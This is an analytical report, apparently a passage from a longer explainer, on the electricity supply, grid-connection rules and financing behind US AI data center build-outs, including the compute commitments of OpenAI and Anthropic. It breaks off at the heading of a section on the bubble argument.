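US developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Projects tend to finish later than planned. As of August 2025, developers planned to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), and they added 83 percent of that. If they complete the same share of their 2026 plans, they will add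 71 GW.

Capacity is also a poor guide to energy. The 2026 plans include 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and only 6.3 GW of natural gas. American solar farms average about a quarter of their rated output over a year and wind farms about a third, while batteries only store electricity generated elsewhere. Even if the gas plants ran most of the time, the full 86 GW would supply an average of roughly 20 GW.

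### What independent forecasters expect

Most forecasts cover all data centers, including those that do no AI work. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. The report is the June 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center. EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund, published another forecast, *Powering Intelligence 2026*.

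| Forecaster | US data centers in 2030 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, June 2026 | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) | Counts the chips and servers that makers expect to ship |
| EPRI, 2026 | 380 to 790 TWh | Counts projects and assumes how many get built |
| International Energy Agency (IEA), April 2025 | About 430 TWh | Counts chips and servers, using older shipment data |

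For the whole world, the IEA's 2025 forecast was about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024.

Anthropic's 50 GW figure is consistent with the laboratory's forecast. At 60 to 80 percent average use, 50 GW amounts to 263 to 350 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use 464 TWh in 2028, 272 TWh more than in 2024, with AI accounting for most of the growth.

The 5 GW training run looks less likely. EPRI and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest run would draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI now expects the largest site by mid-2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater, with about 2.3 GW of IT power. A developer could still reach 5 GW by linking several sites for one run.

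The forecasts partly support OpenAI's request. In the laboratory's central case, data centers add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Smith and colleagues compare this with a national forecast from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, and find that other uses would grow by 926 TWh. Together, these increases would require about 26 GW more average supply every year, compared with the 20 GW that the 2026 additions could provide. Existing plants can cover part of the difference by running for more hours. But two-thirds of the growth comes from other uses, so an AI company that cites the whole shortage as its own need overstates that need.

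### Why the forecasts differ

Small changes in assumptions change the estimate considerably. Smith and colleagues got 578 TWh for 2030 when they cut the number of AI chips by 15 percent. When they kept the original number of chips but assumed that those serving users run at 30 percent of their maximum rather than 20 percent, and draw more power when idle, they got 782 TWh, which is 133 TWh above their original estimate. Companies publish very little about how heavily they use their chips.

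Chip forecasts are unstable. Market analysts recently halved some of their estimates of how many accelerators would ship in 2030 but raised their revenue estimates, because they now expect fewer, more powerful chips. The laboratory also counts every custom AI chip in the world as if it were in the US, which raises its estimate. Its scenarios leave out any future shortage of grid power, so they show how much electricity the expected chips would use if all of them had power.

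Converting energy to capacity adds another choice. The central forecast of 649 TWh equals an average draw of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use half of the grid capacity they request, so

74 GW ÷ 0.5 = 148 GW of grid connections.

If operators could use 75 percent of their capacity, the same energy use would correspond to 99 GW. A headline figure of 148 GW therefore doesn't mean the country needs 148 GW of new power plants.

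Utilities' forecasts often start from customers' requests, which can count one project several times. A developer choosing among four counties may ask four utilities for 500 MW each but build only one data center. When AEP Ohio, a utility around Columbus, required data centers to make firm financial commitments in 2025, the requests in its queue fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the 17 GW that left the queue may have been real projects whose developers could not afford the terms. EPRI adjusts for duplicate requests by discounting projects according to their stage. Its low case includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high case includes all projects in those two stages and 30 percent of those in early planning.

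Forecasts of computing's electricity use have been badly wrong before. In 1999, a Forbes article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used 8 percent of US electricity and that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8 percent figure was about eight times too high. In the 2010s, efficiency gains and the move to large shared facilities kept growth in data centers' electricity use modest (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, 2026).

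Recent errors have been underestimates. Anthropic's report cites a 2023 forecast that AI data centers would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028. Epoch AI's data imply about 33 GW of IT power for AI in November 2026, with a low estimate of 19 GW. EPRI's latest range for 2030 is 60 percent higher than its previous one. The lesson of 1999 is to check what a forecaster measured, because assuming that every large forecast is inflated would have been badly wrong after 2023.

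### The power sources compared

A builder usually cares more about when the power arrives than what it costs. In the imaginary 1 GW data center from the first section, electricity costs about $370 million a year, while the developer pays $10 billion a year for the computing. Paying double for power for a year would add less cost than a two-week delay. So companies buy on-site power that would be too expensive for a steel mill.

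The costs below exclude subsidies and come mainly from a June 2025 comparison by the investment bank Lazard. Gas turbines in particular have become more expensive since then.

| Source | Time to power | Cost per megawatt-hour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One to seven years | $80 to $90, the average US industrial price | The wait, and the cost of upgrades |
| On-site gas | Months for small units; several years for large new turbines | $48 to $109 for an efficient large plant | Turbine shortages and air pollution |
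| Fuel cells | Under a year for the first units | Usually more than a large gas plant | The cells wear out in about five years |
| Restarted nuclear | Three to four years | Set by private contract | Very few plants are suitable |
| New nuclear | Often ten years or more | $141 to $220 | Cost overruns and delays |
| Solar with batteries and some gas | About two years | About $109 at 90 percent solar | Land |
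| Orbit | No commercial supply yet | Unknown | Launch costs, cooling and repairs |

Anthropic reports that new power plants typically wait four to six years for permission to connect to the grid, and that transmission lines finished since 2005 took more than ten years on average. Dominion Energy, the utility for most of Northern Virginia's data centers, warned in 2024 that customers wanting more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state with surplus electricity may still have none to spare at a given substation, because lines, transformers and voltage limits restrict how much can reach it. At the end of 2025, plants totaling 1,312 GW were waiting to connect, about as much capacity as all existing US plants. Many will never be built, so a region with many proposed plants may still not have enough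 power.

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) examines whether power plants are built after data centers arrive. In county data from 2010 to 2024, the estimated increase in generating capacity rose sharply three years after a county's first data center. The confidence interval for that year includes zero, so the three-year estimate is too uncertain to use for grid planning.

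**On-site gas.** About a third of planned data centers are meant to generate their own power, mostly from gas, according to research by the firm Cleanview described in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Small turbines and reciprocating engines (similar to very large truck engines) can arrive on trailers and start within months. They burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than a large combined-cycle plant, which uses its waste heat to drive a second turbine. But large turbines are scarce. By late 2025 GE Vernova, a leading maker, had sold most of its production through 2028, and *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) still lists turbine supply as a constraint on new gas plants.

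A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. If it draws 1 GW at peak and each turbine produces 50 MW, it needs 20 turbines running and perhaps four more to cover repairs and breakdowns. A plan that lists exactly 1 GW of turbines for a 1 GW site has left out either the spares or the grid backup.

**Fuel cells** make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of combustion, so they emit fewer of the pollutants that harm people nearby, though they still emit carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy, the main US supplier, promised Oracle in July 2025 that it could power a whole data center within 90 days. That promise covers the equipment, but a site also needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity.

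**Nuclear plants.** Restarting a closed plant is far cheaper than building one. Constellation Energy expected to spend $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with Microsoft buying the power. As of 2025, it aimed to finish in 2027. The two newest large US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or $16,000 per kilowatt, and came online seven years late. But only a few closed plants are in good enough condition to restart. Smaller reactors may become cheaper once factories make many of them, but Kairos Power's first reactor for Google is due in 2030. A nuclear agreement signed today will therefore rarely supply a data center that opens in 2028.

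**Solar with batteries.** Supplying 1 GW around the clock takes about 4 GW of solar panels, because panels average a quarter of their rated output, and about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. At five acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 20,000 acres. Several cloudy days would drain the batteries, so most designs include gas generators. Researchers at Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids estimated in December 2024 that an off-grid system with 90 percent solar would cost $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for gas turbines alone, and could open in about two years. Batteries are becoming easier to get. Operators added 8.3 GW of them in the first half of 2026 and planned another 14 GW by the end of the year (EIA 2026).

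### Data centers in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and Google calculates that a solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground. Google announced a research project called Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital computing.

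The physics allows it, but the structures would be large. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it must radiate the heat into space. A panel at 60°C that radiates from both sides sheds about 1,250 watts per square meter, so 1 GW of computers needs

10^9 W ÷ 1,250 W/m² = 800,000 m²,

or 0.8 square kilometers of radiators, plus about three square kilometers of solar panels.

Launch costs largely determine whether data centers in orbit make sense. If the whole system weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be a light design, one gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes. At roughly $1,500 per kilogram, near the cheapest recent prices, launching it would cost $15 billion, the same as 40 years of electricity for the hypothetical data center on Earth. At $200 per kilogram, which Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s, it would cost $2 billion, or about five years of electricity.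 Radiation damage, repairs and the short useful life of AI chips would add to both figures. Orbital data centers could therefore matter for plans in the late 2030s, but they would not relieve a power shortage in 2028.

### Flexible operation

Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, usually on the hottest afternoons or coldest mornings. A data center that cuts its power use in those hours can connect before the utility has built anything new. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their annual electricity. That equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but most of the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. The study compares demand with generation and does not account for limits on local power lines, so any one site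 might have no room for new demand.

The trade is attractive for a developer that would otherwise wait. The imaginary data center earns $10 billion a year in rent, so opening a year earlier is worth up to that much, while giving up 0.25 percent of the rent costs $25 million a year.

Trials so far have worked at a small scale. In May 2025 the software company Emerald AI, with Oracle and Nvidia, cut the power use of 256 GPUs in Phoenix by 25 percent for three hours on a hot afternoon. The software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and kept urgent jobs within agreed performance limits. A London trial that December cut the power use of 96 newer GPUs by up to 40 percent. Google operates at a larger scale and reduced its machine-learning work during three grid events in Nebraska in 2024. The Phoenix and London trials each involved well under 1 MW. They show that the software works, but they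 don't show that a company will slow a gigawatt campus when a rival is about to release a model.

How easily a data center can cut its use of grid power also depends on the type of work it does. Developers can pause a training run, but Mughees and colleagues note that a company generally can't postpone an answer that a customer is waiting for. A site that mainly serves customers has to send the requests elsewhere or switch to batteries or backup generators. Running diesel generators would relieve the grid but pollute the air nearby.

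Cuts in demand also have to be gradual. In July 2026 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused more than 3 GW of data center demand to disconnect at once, the largest such event recorded. Voltage rose across the region until operators restored normal conditions. The data centers' protective equipment had disconnected them automatically, without a request from the grid operator.

OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that it designs its data centers to draw less power at peak times. In November 2026 it promised that they would draw less at those times (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). An official who wants to rely on such a promise should have the contract specify how many megawatts the site will cut, for how many hours a year, with how much notice, and what the company will pay if the site doesn't.

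### The federal rules on connecting large loads

As of early December 2026, the US has no single national rule for connecting a data center to the grid. States regulate electricity sales to customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. A very large data center affects both areas. In October 2025, the Department of Energy directed FERC to write rules for "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

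On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. Each operator had to justify its existing rules or propose new ones on five subjects, including faster studies, fair sharing of transmission costs, data centers built beside power plants, and service for flexible customers. Each also had to report how it would secure enough generation. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules. Sorg and Paullin (2026) judged in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

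In October FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, to cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected it because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16 the major grid operators filed new proposals for connecting large customers. PJM's would study large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has already approved one version of flexible service, which lets the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, connect large customers without guaranteeing them power at all times.

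These orders don't cover most of Texas, which has its own grid, or the parts of the Southeast and West without a regional operator. A 2025 Texas law requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, and lets the grid operator order new customers of that size to cut their electricity use in an emergency. Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs* lists the docket numbers for the federal cases, including PJM's, EL26-67.

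### How to tell whether a project has firm power

Firm power is electricity that the supplier must deliver at all hours, except in emergencies. Under a non-firm contract, the customer can be cut off when the grid is short of electricity. A company can truthfully say it has "secured" either kind, so the contract is a better guide than the announcement to how reliable its supply will be.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
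|---|---|---|
| The utility will serve the site | A place in the queue or a letter of intent | A signed service agreement with megawatts for each year and a date for the substation |
| Power will be available at peak hours | A statewide surplus | The word "firm" in the agreement, and named plants or purchases in the utility's resource plan |
| The site will generate its own power | A permit application | An issued air permit, turbine delivery dates, a firm gas pipeline contract and spare units |
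| A new reactor will supply it | A memorandum with a reactor designer | A construction permit and closed financing |

In 2025 the utility DTE Energy asked Michigan regulators to approve a 19-year contract to supply 1,383 MW to the Stargate campus in Saline Township, with a minimum monthly charge and a matching amount of new battery storage. The regulators approved it that December with conditions. The filing is strong evidence because it gives residents the contract's size, length and proposed source of supply, although DTE blacked out many of the terms in the public copy.

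OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, is much less certain. Its first 800 MW will likely be supplied, which is enough for about a tenth of its computers. Power for the rest is uncertain until the new power plants and lines it requires have permits, turbines and financing.

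## What the plans cost and who pays

Chips and the equipment around them make up most of the cost of an AI data center, and they have to be replaced long before the building does. A headline total combines these short-lived and long-lived assets, and often leaves out how many years the money covers and whose money it is.

### The cost of one gigawatt

Epoch AI's estimate for the Abilene campus is $32 billion for 824 MW of IT power, or $39 billion per gigawatt. The estimate falls to $27 billion per gigawatt when divided by the roughly 1.2 GW that the whole site can draw. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. Huang was describing his own company's market, so the Abilene figure is a safer starting point for a site with similar chips.

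Adding up the parts gives another estimate of the cost. At Abilene's ratio of GPUs to power, a site with 1 GW of IT power holds about 485,000 GPUs, or 6,740 racks of 72. Analysts estimate that one rack costs about $3 million to $4 million. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield put the average cost of US data center construction at $11.7 million per megawatt in 2025, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. The networking cost and the way the $12 billion is split below are assumptions.

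To turn each cost into a yearly one, treat it as a loan that the owner repays in equal installments over the life of the asset:

yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the interest rate and n the number of years. The table uses 9 percent.

| Part of a site with 1 GW of IT power | Price | Life | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks of AI chips | $23.6 billion | 5 years | $6.07 billion |
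| Networking and storage | $3.4 billion | 5 years | $0.87 billion |
| Land, building and cooling | $6 billion | 20 years | $0.66 billion |
| Substation, transformers and backup power | $6 billion | 20 years | $0.66 billion |
| Electricity, staff, repairs and insurance | | | $1.10 billion |
| Total | $39 billion | | $9.36 billion |

The site's annual cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It is $13.1 billion if they last three years and $7.8 billion if they last seven. A common mistake is to spread the whole $39 billion over the life of the building, which gives $5.4 billion a year and leaves out most of the cost of replacing the chips. The companies disagree about how long the chips will stay useful. In 2025 Meta lengthened the life it assumes for most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to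 five, citing the pace of AI development.

The tenant then needs enough revenue to cover this cost as well as its staff, sales and other expenses. Anthropic is a useful guide because it was close to breaking even in the first half of 2026, when compute and infrastructure took 55 percent of its revenue. At that ratio, 1 GW requires

$9.4 billion ÷ 0.55 = $17 billion of revenue a year.

A 10 GW plan therefore needs about $170 billion a year from customers, or somewhat more once the landlord and the cloud firm add their profit. An investor can compare that with the company's current sales.

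### Three totals for OpenAI

OpenAI has given three very different totals in less than a year. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years; he had earlier tied the same sum to roughly 30 GW of computing. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation, which the Financial Times reported in September, put the figure at $856 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the February figure was for compute, while the July one was for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

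Dividing each total by its years removes much of the apparent change. The last two rows assume spending from 2026 through 2030.

| Date | Total | What it counts | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments, for about 30 GW | 8 | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute | 5 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure | 5 | $171 billion |

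The February target lowered the yearly average by less than a third, although it looked like a cut of more than half. By July the average had nearly returned to its original level.

In the same presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026, which requires growth of 77 percent a year. It also forecast a total cash burn, or negative free cash flow, of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, meaning that its operating costs and capital spending would exceed the cash it takes in by that amount. In May it had expected to burn about $305 billion, so its forecast cash burn fell while its forecast spending on compute rose.

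These figures are compatible, though they would leave a tight budget for everything other than compute. If revenue grows at a steady 77 percent, it adds up to about $760 billion over the five years. Adding the $278 billion that investors and lenders would have to supply gives $1,038 billion of spending. Compute would take $856 billion of that, leaving $182 billion, or $36 billion a year, for other expenses such as salaries, sales, and Microsoft's share of revenue.

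Stan also suggests that spending could rise while burn fell because partners finance much of the construction. Suppose a landlord and a cloud firm spend $39 billion on a site that opens at the start of 2029, and OpenAI has paid perhaps $20 billion in rent by the end of 2030. An investor should ask whether the $856 billion includes the partners' $39 billion, because if it does, the burn figure leaves out a large part of what the plan costs. If it includes only the rent, the two figures cover the same money.

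If OpenAI's compute spending rises by the same dollar amount each year from the $50 billion it planned for 2026, it would reach about $290 billion in 2030, or 83 percent of forecast revenue. Anthropic broke even when compute spending was 55 percent of its revenue. OpenAI would still need outside money in 2030 unless partners paid much of the cost or the spending had leveled off by then.

### Why reports disagree about Anthropic

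News reports in the fall of 2026 put Anthropic's compute commitments at between $321 billion and $901 billion. Most of these figures came from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which left the overall total blank, so reporters added up the parts themselves. The filing also carried the standard warning that its information was incomplete and could change.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
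|---|---|---|
| $321 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Leases signed by June 30 that had not yet begun |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Purchases of cloud computing |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimate for chips due from 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All commitments in the October filing |
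| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, updated |

Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) shows the layers most clearly. On June 30 Anthropic had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments in addition to the $321.4 billion of leases. Agreements signed after that date added about $245 billion. The three total $832 billion but partly overlap, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's total of about $800 billion. Anthropic also expected to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. It left this estimate out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives and at what price. Forlini included the estimate, but several other reporters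 did not.

Some of the differences are probably errors. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, when Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to only about $105 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research in the first half of 2026, which is more than the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries. Kahn also writes that Anthropic has pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to four suppliers, but that sum includes the most Anthropic could spend with SpaceX's AI division, $120.5 billion.

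The best figure for Anthropic's commitments is the company's own later total of $895.4 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion of that is in agreements that can still be cancelled or that depend on conditions not yet met. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments. Anthropic's commitments were therefore about $682 billion counting only the firmest agreements, and as much as $1.07 trillion counting everything.

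### What Anthropic has to pay, and when

The contracts with the big cloud firms are the hardest to leave. Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033 and $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports the same minimums. Anthropic owes these amounts however little computing it uses, and it can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it.

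Under its agreements with SpaceX, Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expected in December 2026. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left as early as it could, it would pay no more than about $22 billion from December until the last of the capacity ended in June, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion headline total. SpaceX could also cancel while Anthropic still needs the computers.

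The timing of the payments matters more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the November 10 amendment:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

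Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If sales stayed at that rate, the commitments for the next 12 months would take all of its revenue. For compute to take 55 percent of revenue in the second period, sales would have to average about $213 billion a year, three times the current rate. That would require growth of roughly 50 percent a year until mid-2029. Anthropic will probably need more computing than it has signed for, in which case sales would have to grow faster.

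Anthropic's customers have committed to very little of that revenue. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of sales in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, many of whom can stop with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen. That would be cautious if the percentiles are right, but nobody outside the company can check them.

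Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. On November 18 the company sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, which brought in $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the proceeds as $81.3 billion, but $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold stock. The sale brought Anthropic's total to about $210 billion. If revenue covered all of its costs except its compute commitments, that money would cover the commitments until about the end of 2028.

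### Profit, loss and a revalued note

Anthropic's reported net losses can overstate how much its operations lose. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, five times its revenue, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Most of the difference came from notes that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense even though no cash leaves the company. Similar noncash charges made up $21.9 billion of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter.

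The operating result is better evidence of whether the business covers its computing costs. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation for the loss, which is that it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion on matching employees' donations. Without the donations it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing rented at short notice costs far more than capacity reserved years ahead, and the expense of waiting until customers arrive helps explain why the company signs such long contracts.

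### Who carries the risk

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment. Other companies buy the land, electrical transformers and chips, and they borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. OpenAI mostly uses the same arrangement. Several groups therefore share the loss if a frontier developer's sales disappoint.

If a developer fails, its shareholders lose their money before its lenders do. Shareholders have no right to repayment, so a developer can operate on their money for years without earning a profit. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June.

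The big cloud firms also pay for these plans. In early 2026 Amazon planned capital expenditure of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft was spending at a yearly rate of about $150 billion. Together, the four totaled $640 billion to $670 billion, though the companies revise these plans each quarter, and the totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. These firms earn large profits from other businesses and can rent their computers to someone else if a tenant leaves, but they no longer pay for everything out of earnings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own construction.

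Landlords and power suppliers bear risk for longer than chip lessors do. Some of Anthropic's agreements for power and dedicated sites run for 20 years, while its leases of chips from Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, run for five. Global Data Center Hub observes that the owner of a gas plant built for one tenant depends for two decades on that tenant's ability to pay. Anthropic has agreed to pay for the fuel at some of these plants with no upper limit, so it would bear any rise in gas prices there as long as it can pay.

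Private credit funds, which lend money from pension funds, insurers and other investors without going through a bank, finance many of the chips. Usually, a new company that exists only to own one set of chips borrows from the funds to buy them, then leases them to the developer, whose rent repays the loan. The debt appears in the new company's accounts instead of the developer's. If the rent stops, the lenders can seize the chips, but other owners may be trying to sell theirs by then too, which could lower the price.

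Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on securities filings, describes a company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic and owes about $35 billion. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of this, so only about $6 billion depends entirely on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips. Forkast, a news site, puts Anthropic's debt of this kind at $71 billion and mentions a further $36 billion deal, then still preliminary. The $71 billion may already include that deal, since 35 and 36 make 71, so the $35 billion figure is safer to quote.

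### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia's credit support for the first 4.25 GW of the Pike County campus could be worth as much as $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Bloomberg described the sum as spending, but the term "credit support" suggests that Nvidia pays only if OpenAI doesn't. If so, $105 billion is the most Nvidia could lose, and adding it to the cost of the campus would count the same costs twice.

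Its size gives a clue to what it covers. OpenAI's lease lasts 20 years, so

$105 billion ÷ 4.25 GW ÷ 20 years = $1.24 billion per gigawatt a year.

In the cost table above, the building and its power equipment cost $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, so the guarantee is about enough to cover rent on the buildings for the full lease. It would not also cover the chips, since the computing hardware for 4.25 GW would cost about $115 billion.

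Suppose this reading is correct, all 4.25 GW are running, and OpenAI stops paying after five years. SB Energy, the landlord, loses $5.25 billion of rent a year for the remaining 15 years, or about $79 billion in total. It still has to repay its lenders, so it turns to Nvidia for the money. If nobody else wants the site, Nvidia pays the whole $79 billion over time. If another company rents it for 60 percent of the old price, Nvidia pays the difference, or about $32 billion. SB Energy and its lenders lose nothing as long as Nvidia can pay. Whoever ends up owning the chips has no such protection.

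The guarantee might not cover a default during construction. OpenAI pays only for finished capacity, so a half-built hall would bring in no rent to guarantee, and whether Nvidia would have to pay for it depends on the contract. A lender or county official should ask what event triggers payment, whether the guarantee's limit falls as OpenAI pays rent, and whether Nvidia may take over the lease. The guarantee does not cover the later phases of the campus. A failed project could also leave the utility's other customers paying for power lines built to serve it.

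Nvidia's guarantee makes it cheaper for SB Energy to borrow, because lenders can rely on one of the world's most valuable companies as well as on OpenAI. It also concentrates risk, because OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Critics call deals like this circular financing. A supplier invests in a customer or lends it money, and the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier. Sales that depend on the supplier's own money are weak evidence of demand.

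Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is unusually direct. Anthropic can pay its quarterly rent for chips with notes, which are promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and settled the debt five years later, it would owe

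$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^20 = $1.56 billion.

Until then, Anthropic has the use of the chips and Broadcom has received no cash.

One can estimate how much of the demand is circular by comparing what each supplier has invested in Anthropic, or offered to invest, with what Anthropic has agreed to buy from that supplier.

| Supplier | Funding for Anthropic | Anthropic's commitments | Funding as a share |
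|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $13 billion invested, up to $15 billion more | $110.0 billion | 25% |
| Google | $10 billion invested in 2026, up to $20 billion more | $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of notes | $161.2 billion | 26% |

The Google row uses the higher commitment from the November amendment and leaves out Google's investments before 2026. Even if Anthropic received all the promised investment, its suppliers would fund about a quarter of its purchases from them. Customers and other investors would have to fund the rest, so the charge that the demand is fictitious is overstated in Anthropic's case. The suppliers' share can be higher for other companies. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy $100 billion more of Amazon's computing over eight years.

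The suppliers' money also has conditions. Amazon releases its remaining $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, and Google can postpone some of its funding if Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed levels. Weak sales could therefore delay some of Google's money while increasing Anthropic's need for it.

These ties also affect the suppliers' reported profits. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, according to Fortune (2026), and Rijo found that Amazon recorded a non-cash gain of $16.8 billion on it in the first quarter. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose the value of its shares and a $110 billion customer at the same time, so someone who owns stock in both companies is less diversified than they may think.

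### The bubble argument and the reply

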